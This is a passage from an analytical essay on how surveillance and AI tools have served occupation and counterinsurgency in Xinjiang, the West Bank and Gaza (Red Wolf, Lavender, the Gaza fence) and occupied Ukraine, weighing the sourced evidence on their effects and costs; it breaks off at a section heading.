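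The mass detentions in Xinjiang were much closer to what Kalyvas calls indiscriminate violence than to selective violence, and his theory suggests that they should create recruits for the other side. They may well have angered people, but there was no armed organisation nearby for them to join, and the authorities had recalled passports in late 2016, which made it much harder to reach one abroad.

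### The UN assessment and Beijing's reply

The UN human rights office began its assessment, OHCHR (2022), after receiving serious allegations from late 2017 onward. Michelle Bachelet, who led the office, asked China for unrestricted access in September 2018. Three years later she had no progress to report, according to ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*. She visited in May 2022, but her staff relied mainly on official documents, satellite images and interviews with 40 people with first-hand knowledge.

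The UN human rights office published its findings on 31 August 2022. It concluded that China had committed "serious human rights violations" and that allegations of torture were credible, according to UN News' *UN report finds it 'reasonable to conclude' forced labour present in Xinjiang* (2022). It added that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, but did not confirm any estimate of the number of detainees.

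Beijing "firmly opposed" the release of the OHCHR assessment, according to The Geneva Observer's *Note verbale on China's position on the OHCHR Assessment*. The government dismissed the allegations as disinformation in a reply that the UN office published alongside the assessment. It described the camps as schools that taught Mandarin, law and job skills, and said that all the trainees had graduated by the end of 2019. Officials also say that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since December 2016.

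The date is slightly wrong, because local authorities reported the Pishan stabbings in February 2017, but the broader claim is probably close to the truth. Zenz and Leibold, among Beijing's strongest critics, agree that known attacks have subsided. The police could hide a stabbing in a village, but a bombing on the scale of the Urumqi market attack would be much harder to hide. The lack of attacks is not evidence that the detainees were dangerous.

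### Face recognition and protest across China

Face recognition seems to have reduced unrest elsewhere in China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 news-reported incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 to government contracts for face-recognition software in the same prefecture, an administrative unit below the province.

Police buy more of this software after unrest, so a simple comparison would find it in restless places and could make it look useless. The four economists used the weather to get around this. Some weather makes protest more likely, and no police force controls it. A statistical procedure picked out which combinations of 18 weather measures best predicted unrest. The researchers then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more software:

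unrest = 0.918 × weather − 0.227 × (weather × software) + other terms

Where police own an average amount of software, a one-standard-deviation rise in protest-friendly weather raises unrest by 0.918 standard deviations. Where they own one standard deviation more software, the increase is 0.691, about a quarter smaller. Buying cameras along with the software cut the weather's effect by more than half, while cameras alone had no effect. Software that schools, hospitals and other public bodies bought also made no difference, so the result does not simply reflect better-run local governments.

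Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the software, and a larger share of new recruits took desk jobs. An occupier would want to save staff in this way, although in Xinjiang software purchases and police recruitment rose together.

The main estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, though somewhat firmer after adjusting for population. The incidents include protests, demands and threats, but the study does not measure armed attacks, and people who stay at home because of the weather are probably less determined than people who build bombs. The main analysis also omits contracts that provincial governments signed, which make up almost 40 per cent of Xinjiang's contracts. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

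### Software, police or detention

In Xinjiang, the police stations, the platform and the camps were all introduced within about a year, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. The worst run of known attacks was in 2013 and 2014, before any of them. By March 2017 the region had an estimated 7,300 police stations, but officials in Karakax had started training on the app only the month before. Mass detention followed that spring. The last known attack, in February 2017, came when most of the police stations were in place but before the camps filled. This timing is weak evidence about which measure stopped the attacks, because they were already rare, with 15 months between the one at the coal mine and the one in Karakax. It is harder to explain why there have been no known attacks since.

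Dense policing can suppress resistance without advanced software. East Germany had about 4.5 regular police per 1,000 people in 1989, slightly fewer than the estimate for Xinjiang, and its secret police kept their files mostly on paper. The country had little organised resistance for decades, but the regime collapsed within months once its leaders would not shoot demonstrators and Moscow would not rescue it. Chen had also introduced convenience police stations in Tibet in 2011, without a comparable platform or camps on Xinjiang's scale. Tibet stayed mostly quiet under him, but it had little armed resistance before he arrived.

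Detention probably did the most to prevent attacks in the first years. It removed many of the people around whom a movement might have formed, such as religious teachers and people with contacts abroad, and it frightened everyone else. The effect continued after the camps began to close because the authorities sent many people to prison instead. Official figures that Human Rights Watch compiled in 2022 show that Xinjiang had prosecuted more than 540,000 people since 2017.

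The platform probably contributed most by making this control cheaper to maintain. Under Mao, the state confined people to the place where they were registered. The platform lets police stop particular individuals at checkpoints while most people travel to work, so the economy can keep running. It also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, and the authorities detain officials they consider disloyal. An occupier might gain more from monitoring its local recruits than from catching militants, since those recruits' refusal to cooperate is one of the most damaging forms of resistance.

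Associated Press reporters who visited in 2021 found that many checkpoints and street-corner police posts had gone, but that people were still afraid to talk. This is the best evidence that surveillance can hold a population with fewer police, but it doesn't show how much of the fear came from the cameras and how much from the memory of the camps. Police numbers and detention seem to have suppressed unrest, while software helped the state choose whom to detain and may now help it keep control with fewer people. The 2017 platform was crude by today's standards. Better software could take over more of the questioning and data entry, and some Chinese police forces are trying out patrol robots, but neither would have made mass detention unnecessary under the policy Beijing chose.

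### What control costs and how it stands now

Zenz put Xinjiang's domestic security spending in 2017 at about 58 billion yuan ($8.6 billion), nearly double the year before and around 5 per cent of the region's economic output. Even if all of it had gone on the estimated 113,000 police, that would have been about $76,000 each, compared with about $900,000 a year for a US soldier in Iraq. Local recruits and short supply lines explain much of the difference. Xinjiang's government raises only about a third of what it spends and depends on Beijing for most of the rest, so it is unclear whether the region pays for itself. A foreign occupier would also have to fund that subsidy.

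Detention also affected what the state could extract, because the threat of a camp can force people to work in a way that software cannot. Tomoya Obokata, the UN expert on slavery, found it "reasonable to conclude" in 2022 that forced labour had taken place among Uyghurs and other minorities in sectors such as farming and manufacturing. The political consequences for China have been modest. Western governments imposed sanctions on a few officials in 2021, and since June 2022 the United States has barred goods from Xinjiang unless importers can show they were made without forced labour. Chinese voters cannot remove the government over the policy and Chinese media do not criticise it, so the pressure that Mack described has no obvious way to build.

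Chen left his post in December 2021, and two successors have kept the basic system. In August 2024 the UN human rights office said that many of the laws and policies it had identified as problematic were still in place. Xi felt secure enough to visit Urumqi in September 2025 for the region's seventieth anniversary. The government presents the very large number of tourists who now visit as proof that life is normal. Most of the leaked documents date from before 2020, so outsiders know much less about how the police use their software in 2025 and 2026 than about how they used it in 2017.

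## Face recognition and computer-generated targets in the West Bank and Gaza

Israel captured the West Bank from Jordan and the Gaza Strip from Egypt in the 1967 war, and more than 5 million Palestinians now live in the two territories. Israeli soldiers still raid towns and staff checkpoints in the West Bank, where cameras and databases help them much as they help the police in Xinjiang. Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers from Gaza in 2005 and relied on a fence fitted with sensors until 2023. It has since fought a war there in which software proposed many of the targets.

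The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, said in a July 2024 advisory opinion that Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territories was unlawful. Israel rejects the opinion and calls the West Bank disputed land. About 500,000 Israeli settlers live there, not counting East Jerusalem, so Israel has reasons to stay that the United States never had in Iraq.

### Cameras at the checkpoints

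Amnesty International describes three connected military systems in the West Bank. Wolf Pack is a database of what the army knows about Palestinians, including their addresses, their relatives and whether the authorities want to question them. Blue Wolf is a phone app that lets a soldier on patrol look up a person in Wolf Pack. Red Wolf, which the army has used since 2022, scans faces at checkpoints in the city of Hebron.

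Hebron's old centre, which Israel controls directly, has some 33,000 Palestinian residents and several hundred settlers. At Checkpoint 56, at least 24 cameras cover the outside of the barrier, according to Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023). Red Wolf, a face recognition system, compares the face of each Palestinian who enters with stored images and shows the soldier a colour. Green means the person may pass, yellow means the soldier should stop them for questioning, and red means the soldier should arrest them. If a face is not in the system, Red Wolf adds it. The databases contain only Palestinians, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*, and settlers do not have to use these checkpoints.

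Amnesty relied on residents and soldiers, not on the software, and says only that there is "strong evidence" that the three systems are linked. The army replied that it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations". Former soldiers told the Washington Post in 2021 that commanders had units compete to photograph the most Palestinians for Blue Wolf, with prizes such as a night off.

As in Iraq, a clean record does not prove that someone is harmless. A man with no record of militancy gets a green light even if he plans to stab a soldier that morning. The cameras also record only people who pass them, and the armed groups that grew after 2021 were strongest in the refugee camps of the northern West Bank, where Israel had no permanent checkpoints.

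### The Hebron turret and software that finds new houses

In September 2022 the army mounted a remote-controlled turret above a Hebron checkpoint. The Israeli company Smart Shooter built it to fire sponge-tipped bullets, stun grenades and tear gas. An operator picks a target on a screen, and image-processing software keeps the weapon aimed as the person moves. The army said it was testing the turret for crowd control and would not use live ammunition. Two months later, Associated Press reporters described two similar turrets on a guard tower above the al-Arroub refugee camp. A turret keeps one soldier out of range of stones, but it cannot search a bag or make an arrest, and the army kept soldiers at the checkpoint below.

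Software can find new houses more easily than it can identify people, who can change phones or hide in a crowd. The Civil Administration, a military body, runs planning in the 60 per cent of the West Bank under full Israeli control and rejects nearly all Palestinian applications to build there. Software can compare aerial photographs taken at different times and mark new structures, and inspectors can then order the owners to demolish them. This makes land easier to control but does little to help find armed men.

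### How many troops the West Bank still takes

The army kept about 13 battalions in the West Bank in quiet years, about 25 in early 2023 and a little over 20 in 2025. At 500 to 800 soldiers per battalion, the 2025 deployment was roughly 10,000 to 18,000 soldiers, or 3 to 5 for every 1,000 Palestinians. This excludes the paramilitary Border Police and armed settlers. It also excludes some 35,000 members of the security forces of the Palestinian Authority, which has limited self-rule in the towns. They do not take Israeli orders, but they share intelligence with Israel and arrest members of Hamas, the Islamist movement that is the Authority's main rival. Counting the Authority's forces raises the ratio to around 15 per 1,000, close to the peak in Afghanistan. Israel's surveillance of the West Bank therefore comes on top of a large security force, much of which is Palestinian.

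Shootings recorded by the army in the West Bank rose from 61 in 2021 to nearly 300 in 2022, while the cameras spread. Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, counts a broader group of "significant attacks", including stabbings and bombings. It recorded 414 in the West Bank and Jerusalem in 2023 and 231 in 2024. Attacks fell by nearly 80 per cent in 2025, by the army's count.

The cameras may have kept an even larger wave in check, so this does not show that they failed. But the timing of the fall suggests that soldiers caused it. In January 2025 the army entered the refugee camps of Jenin, Tulkarm and Nur Shams, drove out about 40,000 people by the UN's estimate, demolished hundreds of buildings and stayed. Palestinian Authority forces had begun their own operation in Jenin the month before. Like the police in Xinjiang, the army mostly acted against whole neighbourhoods, even though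 it had one of the world's most detailed records of who lived in them.

### Why the Gaza fence failed

Hamas won the Palestinian elections of 2006 and seized sole control of Gaza in 2007. Israel and Egypt then blockaded the strip. Israel also built a $1.1 billion barrier along the 40-mile border, with radar, cameras, underground sensors and remote-controlled weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*. Israel finished the barrier in December 2021. Hardly any soldiers guarded it, according to Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology*.

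On 7 October 2023, rocket fire sent the soldiers monitoring the screens into shelters. Drones and snipers then knocked out the cameras and remote-controlled guns, according to The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*. Fighters cut, blasted and bulldozed through the Gaza fence in dozens of places. Over the following hours, more than 5,000 people crossed, while about 770 soldiers were on duty along the border. Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

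The army published the results of its inquiries in February 2025. According to DW, intelligence officers had vastly underestimated Hamas for years and regarded it as a secondary threat that Israel could manage. Ynetnews reports that the army had reduced its troops on the border because it trusted the barrier. The army and Shin Bet also concluded that they had relied too much on technology and too little on people. An army official told JNS that Israel could no longer "allow a threat to develop near the border".

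Some officials who worked on the fence project instead told Israeli television that the advanced technology never arrived. According to The Jerusalem Post, one officer said that two robots patrolled when journalists visited, and "Other than that, they did nothing". If so, the fence provides little evidence about what good sensors could do.

Israel had enough information to expect an attack even without better equipment. Its intelligence services had obtained a copy of Hamas's plan more than a year before the attack, but officers had judged it beyond the group's abilities. The young women who watched the border cameras had reported fighters rehearsing. Better software might have ranked those reports higher, but this would have helped only if commanders who believed that Hamas did not want a war had accepted the warning.

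The fence saved money on guards for almost two years, but its failure led to a war that has cost Israel many times the price of the fence. An occupier that replaces sentries with machines would face a similar risk, because opponents can study a fixed system for months and disable many parts of it at once.

### How the software produced targets

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) already had two target recommendation systems when the war began. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender rates people. Common Dreams quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, as saying that Israel once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in one day.

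Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war described the process to him:

1. Engineers gave the software data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learned which features they shared. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, gives examples for such a system, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.
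2. The software compared most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with those features and gave almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
3. Officers chose the score above which a person counted as a target. When they ran short of targets, they lowered it. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people.
4. An officer spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to check from the voice that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks.
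5. Tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when the target's phone showed that he had come home.
6. The air force bombed the house, usually at night. For junior men it mostly used unguided bombs, which are cheaper and can bring down the whole building.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred of the people Lavender had flagged and found that 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. The army then approved the list for general use. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would not have belonged to Hamas. This is much more accurate than the predictive policing example for Xinjiang, partly because tens of thousands of Gazans belonged to armed groups, so there were far more militants to find.

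The 90 per cent figure also depends on who was counted as Hamas. One source said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to choose civilians with similar calling patterns. Police and rescue workers appeared on the list when officers lowered the threshold. A sample drawn at a higher threshold is weak evidence of the accuracy of names added after it was lowered. Some errors arose because a militant might give his phone to a son or a brother, whom the army would then bomb instead.

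At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about 26 working days. Before the war, officers had to gather evidence on each man and find out where he lived and when he was at home, which the army could do for a few dozen senior commanders but not for every member of Hamas.

Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The limit fell to five at one point and later rose again. When the target was a senior commander, the army sometimes approved more than 100 civilian deaths.

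The software's error rate had little effect on the share of civilians among the dead, as one officer's example shows. In it, the army bombs 100 homes, each with one marked man and ten relatives inside, and kills everyone. If every marked man is a militant, 1,000 of the 1,100 dead are civilians, or 91 per cent. If ten of the marked men are not militants, the figure is 1,010, or 92 per cent. The decision to attack men at home caused nearly all the civilian deaths. Even with perfect identification, the violence would have been far from selective, because families died because of where they lived.

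### What the army denies and what others have confirmed

The army says that the investigation misdescribes both tools. According to its account (IDF 2024, updated October 2026), the Gospel suggests objects that an analyst might examine, and Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence. It says that an analyst must check the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians. The rules forbid approving strikes by category. The army calls claims that the tools select targets on their own "completely false".

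Much of the army's account is compatible with what the officers said, because the army describes its rules and the officers describe how people worked under pressure. A 20-second check, for example, could count as a check under those rules. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) presents both accounts. Some of the claims, however, directly contradict each other. The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Yet in a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre had described a tool that rates people by their similarity to known militants. He was talking about the fighting of May 2021, so the lecture shows that the army had such a tool but not how officers used Lavender in 2023.

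Other reporters have since supported parts of the +972 account. The Washington Post found in December 2024 that AI had quickly refilled the army's list of targets, which kept the bombing going without a break, and that senior officers had argued for years about the quality of its intelligence. According to The Jerusalem Post, the army told The Washington Post that the tools had, if anything, "minimized collateral damage and raised the accuracy" of human decisions. The New York Times, also in December 2024, reported that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even against ordinary fighters. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said they remained lawful.

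Abraham returned to the subject in *NAZA*, a 2026 film he made with Rachel Szor and named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. One of its 24 anonymous interviewees said that Lavender had linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members with a 15 per cent margin of error. Another described approval for up to 500 civilian deaths in a strike on one man. The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film gives no date, name or second source for the strike, and that its English subtitles make some statements sound more definite than the Hebrew. The objections are fair. The film adds witnesses, but it does not independently confirm the first investigation because it comes from the same journalist.

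The army has confirmed that both tools exist, and there is strong evidence for looser limits on civilian deaths. But the 37,000 names, the 10 per cent error rate and the 20-second approvals still rest mostly on the accounts of a few anonymous officers. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully check the claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders. The officers also disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One said it stopped after a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with the others' statement that approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war.

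Even if the practice lasted for the first six weeks, it cannot account for most of the deaths. About 15,000 people died in that period, roughly a fifth of the toll by late 2026. Later deaths came from a war that included ground assaults, artillery and strikes on targets found in other ways.

Ground troops also brought face recognition to Gaza. In November 2023, soldiers at a checkpoint detained the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha after software wrongly matched him to a list of wanted people, officers told the New York Times. He said soldiers beat him before releasing him two days later. This kind of mistake can at least be corrected by releasing the person, which is not possible after a mistaken airstrike.

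### How many fighters Israel killed and Hamas replaced

By October 2026 more than 73,000 Palestinians had died in Gaza, according to its Hamas-run health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians. The Israeli military considers the total largely accurate. Senior officers estimate that two or three civilians died for each fighter, which would mean between 18,000 and 24,000 dead fighters and about 50,000 dead civilians. The civilian share may be higher. In August 2025 the Guardian and +972 reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May, when the overall toll was about 53,000. The army disputed the figures, and the database would have missed fighters nobody could identify.

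Israel killed many of the people it most wanted to kill. According to Ynetnews' *'We will get every last one'*, Israel's intelligence chief told ministers that 4,000 of the 6,000 Gazans who had crossed the fence on 7 October were dead. Many of the attackers had filmed themselves, which made them easier to identify than the average Hamas member. Nearly all of Hamas's senior commanders from 2023 are also dead.

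The number of fighters has fallen much less. Hamas's military wing had an estimated 35,000 members before the war and 25,000 in a later Israeli assessment, according to The Yeshiva World's *SECURITY ESTIMATE*. The Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 gave a range of 25,000 to 30,000, and a military estimate published by the newspaper Haaretz put the figure at 30,000 to 40,000, as The Times of Israel's *Israel tells US Hamas doesn’t plan to disarm* reports. These estimates imply how many people Hamas has recruited:

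recruits = fighters now − fighters before the war + fighters killed

If Hamas has 25,000 fighters now and 18,000 to 24,000 were killed, it must have recruited between 8,000 and 14,000 new ones, enough to replace roughly half of the dead. If it has 40,000 now, it must have recruited 23,000 to 29,000, more than the number killed. Both ranges are probably too low because the calculation leaves out fighters whom Israel captured or crippled. A US assessment from January 2025, that Hamas had recruited almost as many people as it had lost, falls between the two. The estimates are rough, and the officials who supplied them have an interest in high figures because a large and growing Hamas helps the case for another offensive.

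Anger over the bombing may explain some of this recruitment. One of the officers in the +972 investigation expected that in ten years Hamas would find it much easier to recruit from bereaved families. But Israeli officials told Ynetnews that Hamas also offers far more pay than most young men in Gaza could otherwise earn, and that it can recruit because it still governs. A source in Gaza told i24NEWS's *خاص* that most of the men who joined in 2024 came from a reserve militia Hamas already had, and that instructors trained them in damaged flats to use light weapons and anti-tank missiles. So, unlike the comparison of Vietnamese hamlets, the evidence from Gaza cannot show how much of the recruitment the strikes caused.

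### Fewer attacks on Israel

Israel has done better at preventing attacks than at reducing Hamas's numbers. The officials who spoke to Ynetnews said Hamas could no longer invade southern Israel and had only limited rocket capability left. Its fighters cannot train in the open without risking a strike, so they are less skilled, and each replacement commander tends to have less experience than the last.

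Surveillance and targeting software probably contributed to this, since a commander who must avoid phones and keep moving finds it hard to organise anything large. Ground troops seem to have contributed at least as much. Israeli soldiers now control the Rafah crossing and occupy the land from which Hamas launched the 2023 attack. The officials called Hamas's loss of the Egyptian border a dramatic change, because smugglers had brought most of the group's weapons that way. Even so, Israel's domestic security chief warned ministers in October 2026 that Hamas was planning an attack or a kidnapping around the time of the Israeli election.

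### What the war cost Israel

Israel called up about 300,000 reservists in October 2023, in a country of fewer than 10 million people. Some served several tours of two months or more, and by 2025 commanders were reporting that fewer were turning up. That year the army said it was short of about 12,000 soldiers. The government was also in a long dispute over drafting ultra-Orthodox men, most of whom do not serve. AI may have sped up the search for targets, but the army still needed infantry to clear buildings and tunnels.

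By the end of 2025, about 470 Israeli soldiers had died in the ground offensive in Gaza and in operations along its border. More than 300 others had died on 7 October. The defence ministry had treated some 20,000 wounded soldiers by the end of 2025, and more than half of them had mental health conditions. The Bank of Israel expected the war to cost about 250 billion shekels between 2023 and 2025, about an eighth of one year's national output.

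The legal and diplomatic consequences are harder to measure. South Africa brought a genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice in December 2023, which Israel contests. In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister for alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity, which both men deny. Britain, France, Canada and Australia recognised a Palestinian state in September 2025. That month Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200 had stored millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. An occupier with its own cloud computing and AI would not face such a cutoff.

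These costs put pressure on Israel but did not drive it out. Most Israelis saw the war as a fight for survival, at least at the start, so it was not the kind of limited war in which Mack predicted a loss of will. Israel also had the backing of the United States, which provided more than $20 billion in military aid in the war's first two years and vetoed several Security Council resolutions that called for a ceasefire. President Trump's pressure and most Israelis' wish to free the hostages produced the ceasefire of October 2025.

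### Who governs Gaza

Israel holds 70 per cent of Gaza according to Weiss (2026), and more than 60 per cent according to officials who spoke to Ynetnews. Very few Palestinians live in the area Israel holds. Soldiers have levelled entire towns and taken nearly all the farmland. Around 2 million people live in the remaining third or so of the strip, where Hamas rules. Israel therefore controls most of the land but not the population, and its soldiers avoid most of the policing that Quinlivan's ratios cover.

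Under the ceasefire plan, which the UN Security Council endorsed in November 2025, Hamas was to disarm, an international force was to take over security and a committee of Palestinian technocrats was to run Gaza. Weiss reports an assessment that Hamas's leaders still refuse to give up their weapons or transfer control. Israeli officials believe that Hamas would accept a committee that handled civilian life while Hamas's own people kept their posts under it. The Yeshiva World's *HAMAS REBUILDING* gives an Israeli estimate of about 80,000 personnel, or about 40 for every 1,000 residents, presumably including officials and police as well as fighters.

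Israel has tried to build a local alternative to Hamas by arming Palestinian clans and militias that oppose it. The leader of the best-known militia, the Popular Forces near Rafah, was Yasser Abu Shabab, who was killed in December 2025. Israeli security officials now say that the clans have lost much of their influence and that nobody seriously challenges Hamas's rule. As in Somalia, drones cannot protect residents who defy the local armed group. Hamas arrests people it accuses of working with Israel, and its gunmen shot several in public soon after the ceasefire.

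The Israeli army is preparing to move large numbers of civilians and send ground troops into central Gaza City. If it then governed the strip's 2.1 million people with 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 residents, it would need 42,000 of them in place. If only a third of the force were deployed at any time, the army would need 126,000 soldiers in total, about three-quarters of Israel's active military, unless reservists or Palestinians filled some of the posts.

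## Resistance under Russian surveillance in occupied Ukraine

Russia governs both the land and the people in the fifth of Ukraine that it occupies, whereas Israel controls most of Gaza's land but leaves most of its people under Hamas. In 2014 Russia took Crimea and backed armed separatists who seized part of the Donbas, the industrial region in the east. In February 2022 it invaded the rest of the country, and that autumn it declared four more regions to be part of Russia. Ukrainian officials estimate that about 6 million people still live under Russian rule.

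Many writers in 2022 expected a guerrilla war in occupied Ukraine. The Hill's *Could insurgency offer Ukraine a decisive edge?* predicted Europe's first large-scale insurgency since Ukrainians fought Soviet rule in the 1940s. Persuasion's *Why a Ukrainian Insurgency Would Succeed* argued that popular support would sustain one, while The Week's *Why a Ukrainian insurgency against Russia is likely to fail* disagreed. No large insurgency appeared. Instead, Ukrainians built a secret network of informants and saboteurs that mostly serves Ukraine's army.

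Russia does not let UN monitors into the territory, so they rely on Russian laws, court records and interviews, mostly with people who have left. Those people probably had worse experiences than the average resident, so their accounts are better evidence of what the authorities do than of how often they do it.

### How filtration works

Filtration is a security screening that decides who may pass. Russian forces used it on a large scale in spring 2022 on people fleeing Mariupol, a port the Russian army had largely destroyed in a siege. Officers photographed the travellers, took their fingerprints, searched their phones and asked about their politics and any relatives in the Ukrainian army. People who passed could travel on, and some who failed went to prison. A senior UN human rights official, Ilze Brands Kehris, told the Security Council that September that her office had documented the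 practice, including forced nudity during searches. Russia's ambassador replied that it was an ordinary registration procedure.

Since late 2023, Ukrainians who want to return to occupied territory have had to go through filtration at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport. According to *Forced displacement from territory of Ukraine occupied by the Russian Federation* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), border guards may turn people away for a photograph of a soldier or a message supporting Ukraine. They may also refuse someone whose phone has too little on it, which they take as proof that the owner has wiped it. They refused entry to a renovation worker because they thought his 171 contacts were too few for his trade. Judges had rejected all 35 appeals against refusals that OHCHR found in court records.

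Filtration is best at finding former soldiers, police officers and activists, because their pasts are on record. As at the Hebron checkpoints, people with clean records get through, including some who later decide to resist. Artem Timofeev, from Donetsk, got a Russian passport to move freely. He then organised the logistics for Operation Spider's Web, in which Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia to attack bomber bases in June 2025.

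### Passports, phones and detention

Russia has forced most of the remaining residents to take its citizenship. A 2023 decree threatened them with deportation unless they became citizens or legalised their stay as foreigners by July 2024. President Vladimir Putin later extended the deadline to 10 September 2025. The *Ninth Interim Report on reported violations of international humanitarian law* (2026), published by ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, includes 53 testimonies about the pressure. Without a Russian passport, residents can lose access to hospitals, pensions, jobs and their own homes. One witness from the Kherson region went to a hospital after a grandmother's minor stroke, and the guards said a Russian passport and insurance were required first.

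Holding a Russian passport is therefore poor evidence of loyalty. Passports help the occupier by putting each resident on file and making men aged 18 to 30 liable for conscription. OHCHR believes that Russia has drafted thousands of them.

Communications are under similar control. CSIS's *Thresholds of Survival*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, draws on interviews with people involved in the resistance. It describes three main controls:

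- Almost all internet traffic passes through points that the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, monitors.
- Buyers of SIM cards must register their biometrics, which makes it very hard to use a phone anonymously.
- Max, a state-backed app that Russia introduced across the territory in September 2025, combines messaging, banking and public services and shares its data with the FSB's system.

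Russian authorities have also added street cameras, and soldiers search phones at checkpoints. The authorities block WhatsApp and Signal or treat their use as suspicious, so many informants use Telegram's secret chats, which are less secure. CSIS does not show how well the FSB analyses this data, and CSIS's sources could know that agents were caught without knowing how.

Punishments range from fines to long prison sentences. OHCHR found 1,876 fines and 12 criminal convictions under speech laws in the court records it could see, mostly from Crimea. In August 2025 a court sentenced a 49-year-old woman to 15 years for treason because she had painted "Mykhailivka is Ukraine" on a wall. Her sister said the woman came to the trial with broken teeth.

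CSIS cites a UN figure of at least 15,250 civilians detained between February 2022 and August 2025, though the number seems to have come from Ukrainian authorities. That is about one in 400 of the people remaining in occupied territory, compared with up to one in 13 of Xinjiang's Turkic Muslims. But fear can spread well beyond the people detained. Ukrinform's *Civilian detainees face torture in Russian-occupied Ukraine* reports that the UN office has interviewed 215 released civilians since June 2023, most of whom described torture such as beatings and electric shocks.

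### From street protests to coordinates

Resistance was public at first. On 5 March 2022 protesters filled the main square of Kherson, a southern city that Russian troops had just captured, and demonstrations soon spread to nearby towns, according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of academics. Soldiers broke up the protests with tear gas, stun grenades and gunfire, and seized organisers. The large demonstrations had ended by about May.

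Some unarmed groups continued to resist in secret. Members of the Yellow Ribbon movement tie ribbons and put up leaflets, and other residents keep their children in online Ukrainian lessons. Artem Kariakin, a resistance figure whom CSIS quotes, warned in 2024 that badly planned protests of this kind could become a "conveyor belt" to the FSB.

Some resisters attacked people who worked for Russia. In June 2022 a car bomb in Kherson killed Dmytro Savluchenko, an official in the occupation administration. That August gunmen killed Oleksii Kovalov, a member of Ukraine's parliament who had joined the occupation authorities. Ukrainian intelligence claimed some later killings, so it is often unclear whether local people or state agents were responsible. The killings may have made officials harder to recruit. The Conversation reported in 2022 that Russia was not finding enough collaborators. CSIS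 found that Moscow kept replacing local leaders with Russian administrators in 2023 and 2024, though Moscow may simply have distrusted the locals.

The best-known armed groups are Rukh Oporu, which answers to Ukraine's special operations forces, and ATESH, which Ukrainians and Crimean Tatars founded in 2022. Their members burn vehicles and damage railway equipment, but passing information to Ukraine now matters more. A resident who notices an ammunition depot sends its location to a coordinator. Analysts in free Ukraine check the report against other sources, and the army may then attack the depot with a missile or drone. Agents work alone and do not know one another, so the FSB cannot use one to find the rest. CSIS describes three to five coordinators for a district of about 700,000 people. At that rate, 26 to 43 coordinators could cover the whole occupied population.

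Gathering information from civilians under occupation puts them in great danger. ODIHR received allegations that Ukrainian authorities had used information about Russian positions from children living under occupation. Russia also forces some residents to cooperate, and Ukraine may later prosecute them under vague collaboration laws.

### Counting what the groups claim

It is hard to tell whether resistance is growing or shrinking. CSIS interviewees estimated that only about 20 per cent of acts of resistance become public. If the groups became more secretive and that share fell to 10 per cent, reported attacks would halve even if the real number stayed the same. CSIS's review of public reports from December 2024 to October 2025 found mostly vehicle fires, sabotage of transport and attacks on supplies, with the most activity in the south.

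Much of the public record comes from the groups themselves. In September 2026 ATESH said it had disabled four railway relay cabinets in Russia's Voronezh region and delayed supplies to Russian forces near Lyman in eastern Ukraine (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's Vivaldi counteroffensive near Lyman just got help from behind Russian lines*). The group also claimed to have cut power to Russian bases in the occupied port of Berdiansk, but UNN's *Partisans disrupted the operation of Russian military facilities in Berdiansk* notes that nobody had independently confirmed the damage. In October 2026 Ukraine's special operations forces published a map of resistance acts they say they have verified, and said it shows only a small part of the resistance (UA.News, *The SSO has created an interactive map of Ukrainian resistance under occupation*).

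Exaggerated claims about the resistance are a problem. CSIS, which supports the resistance, reports that some partisan groups were invented and some operations were staged. Russia has reasons to understate resistance, because it wants to look in control, and to overstate it, because it uses terrorism charges to justify arrests. There is good evidence for the general pattern of sabotage and spying, but not for the effect of most individual attacks.

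### How many people guard the territory

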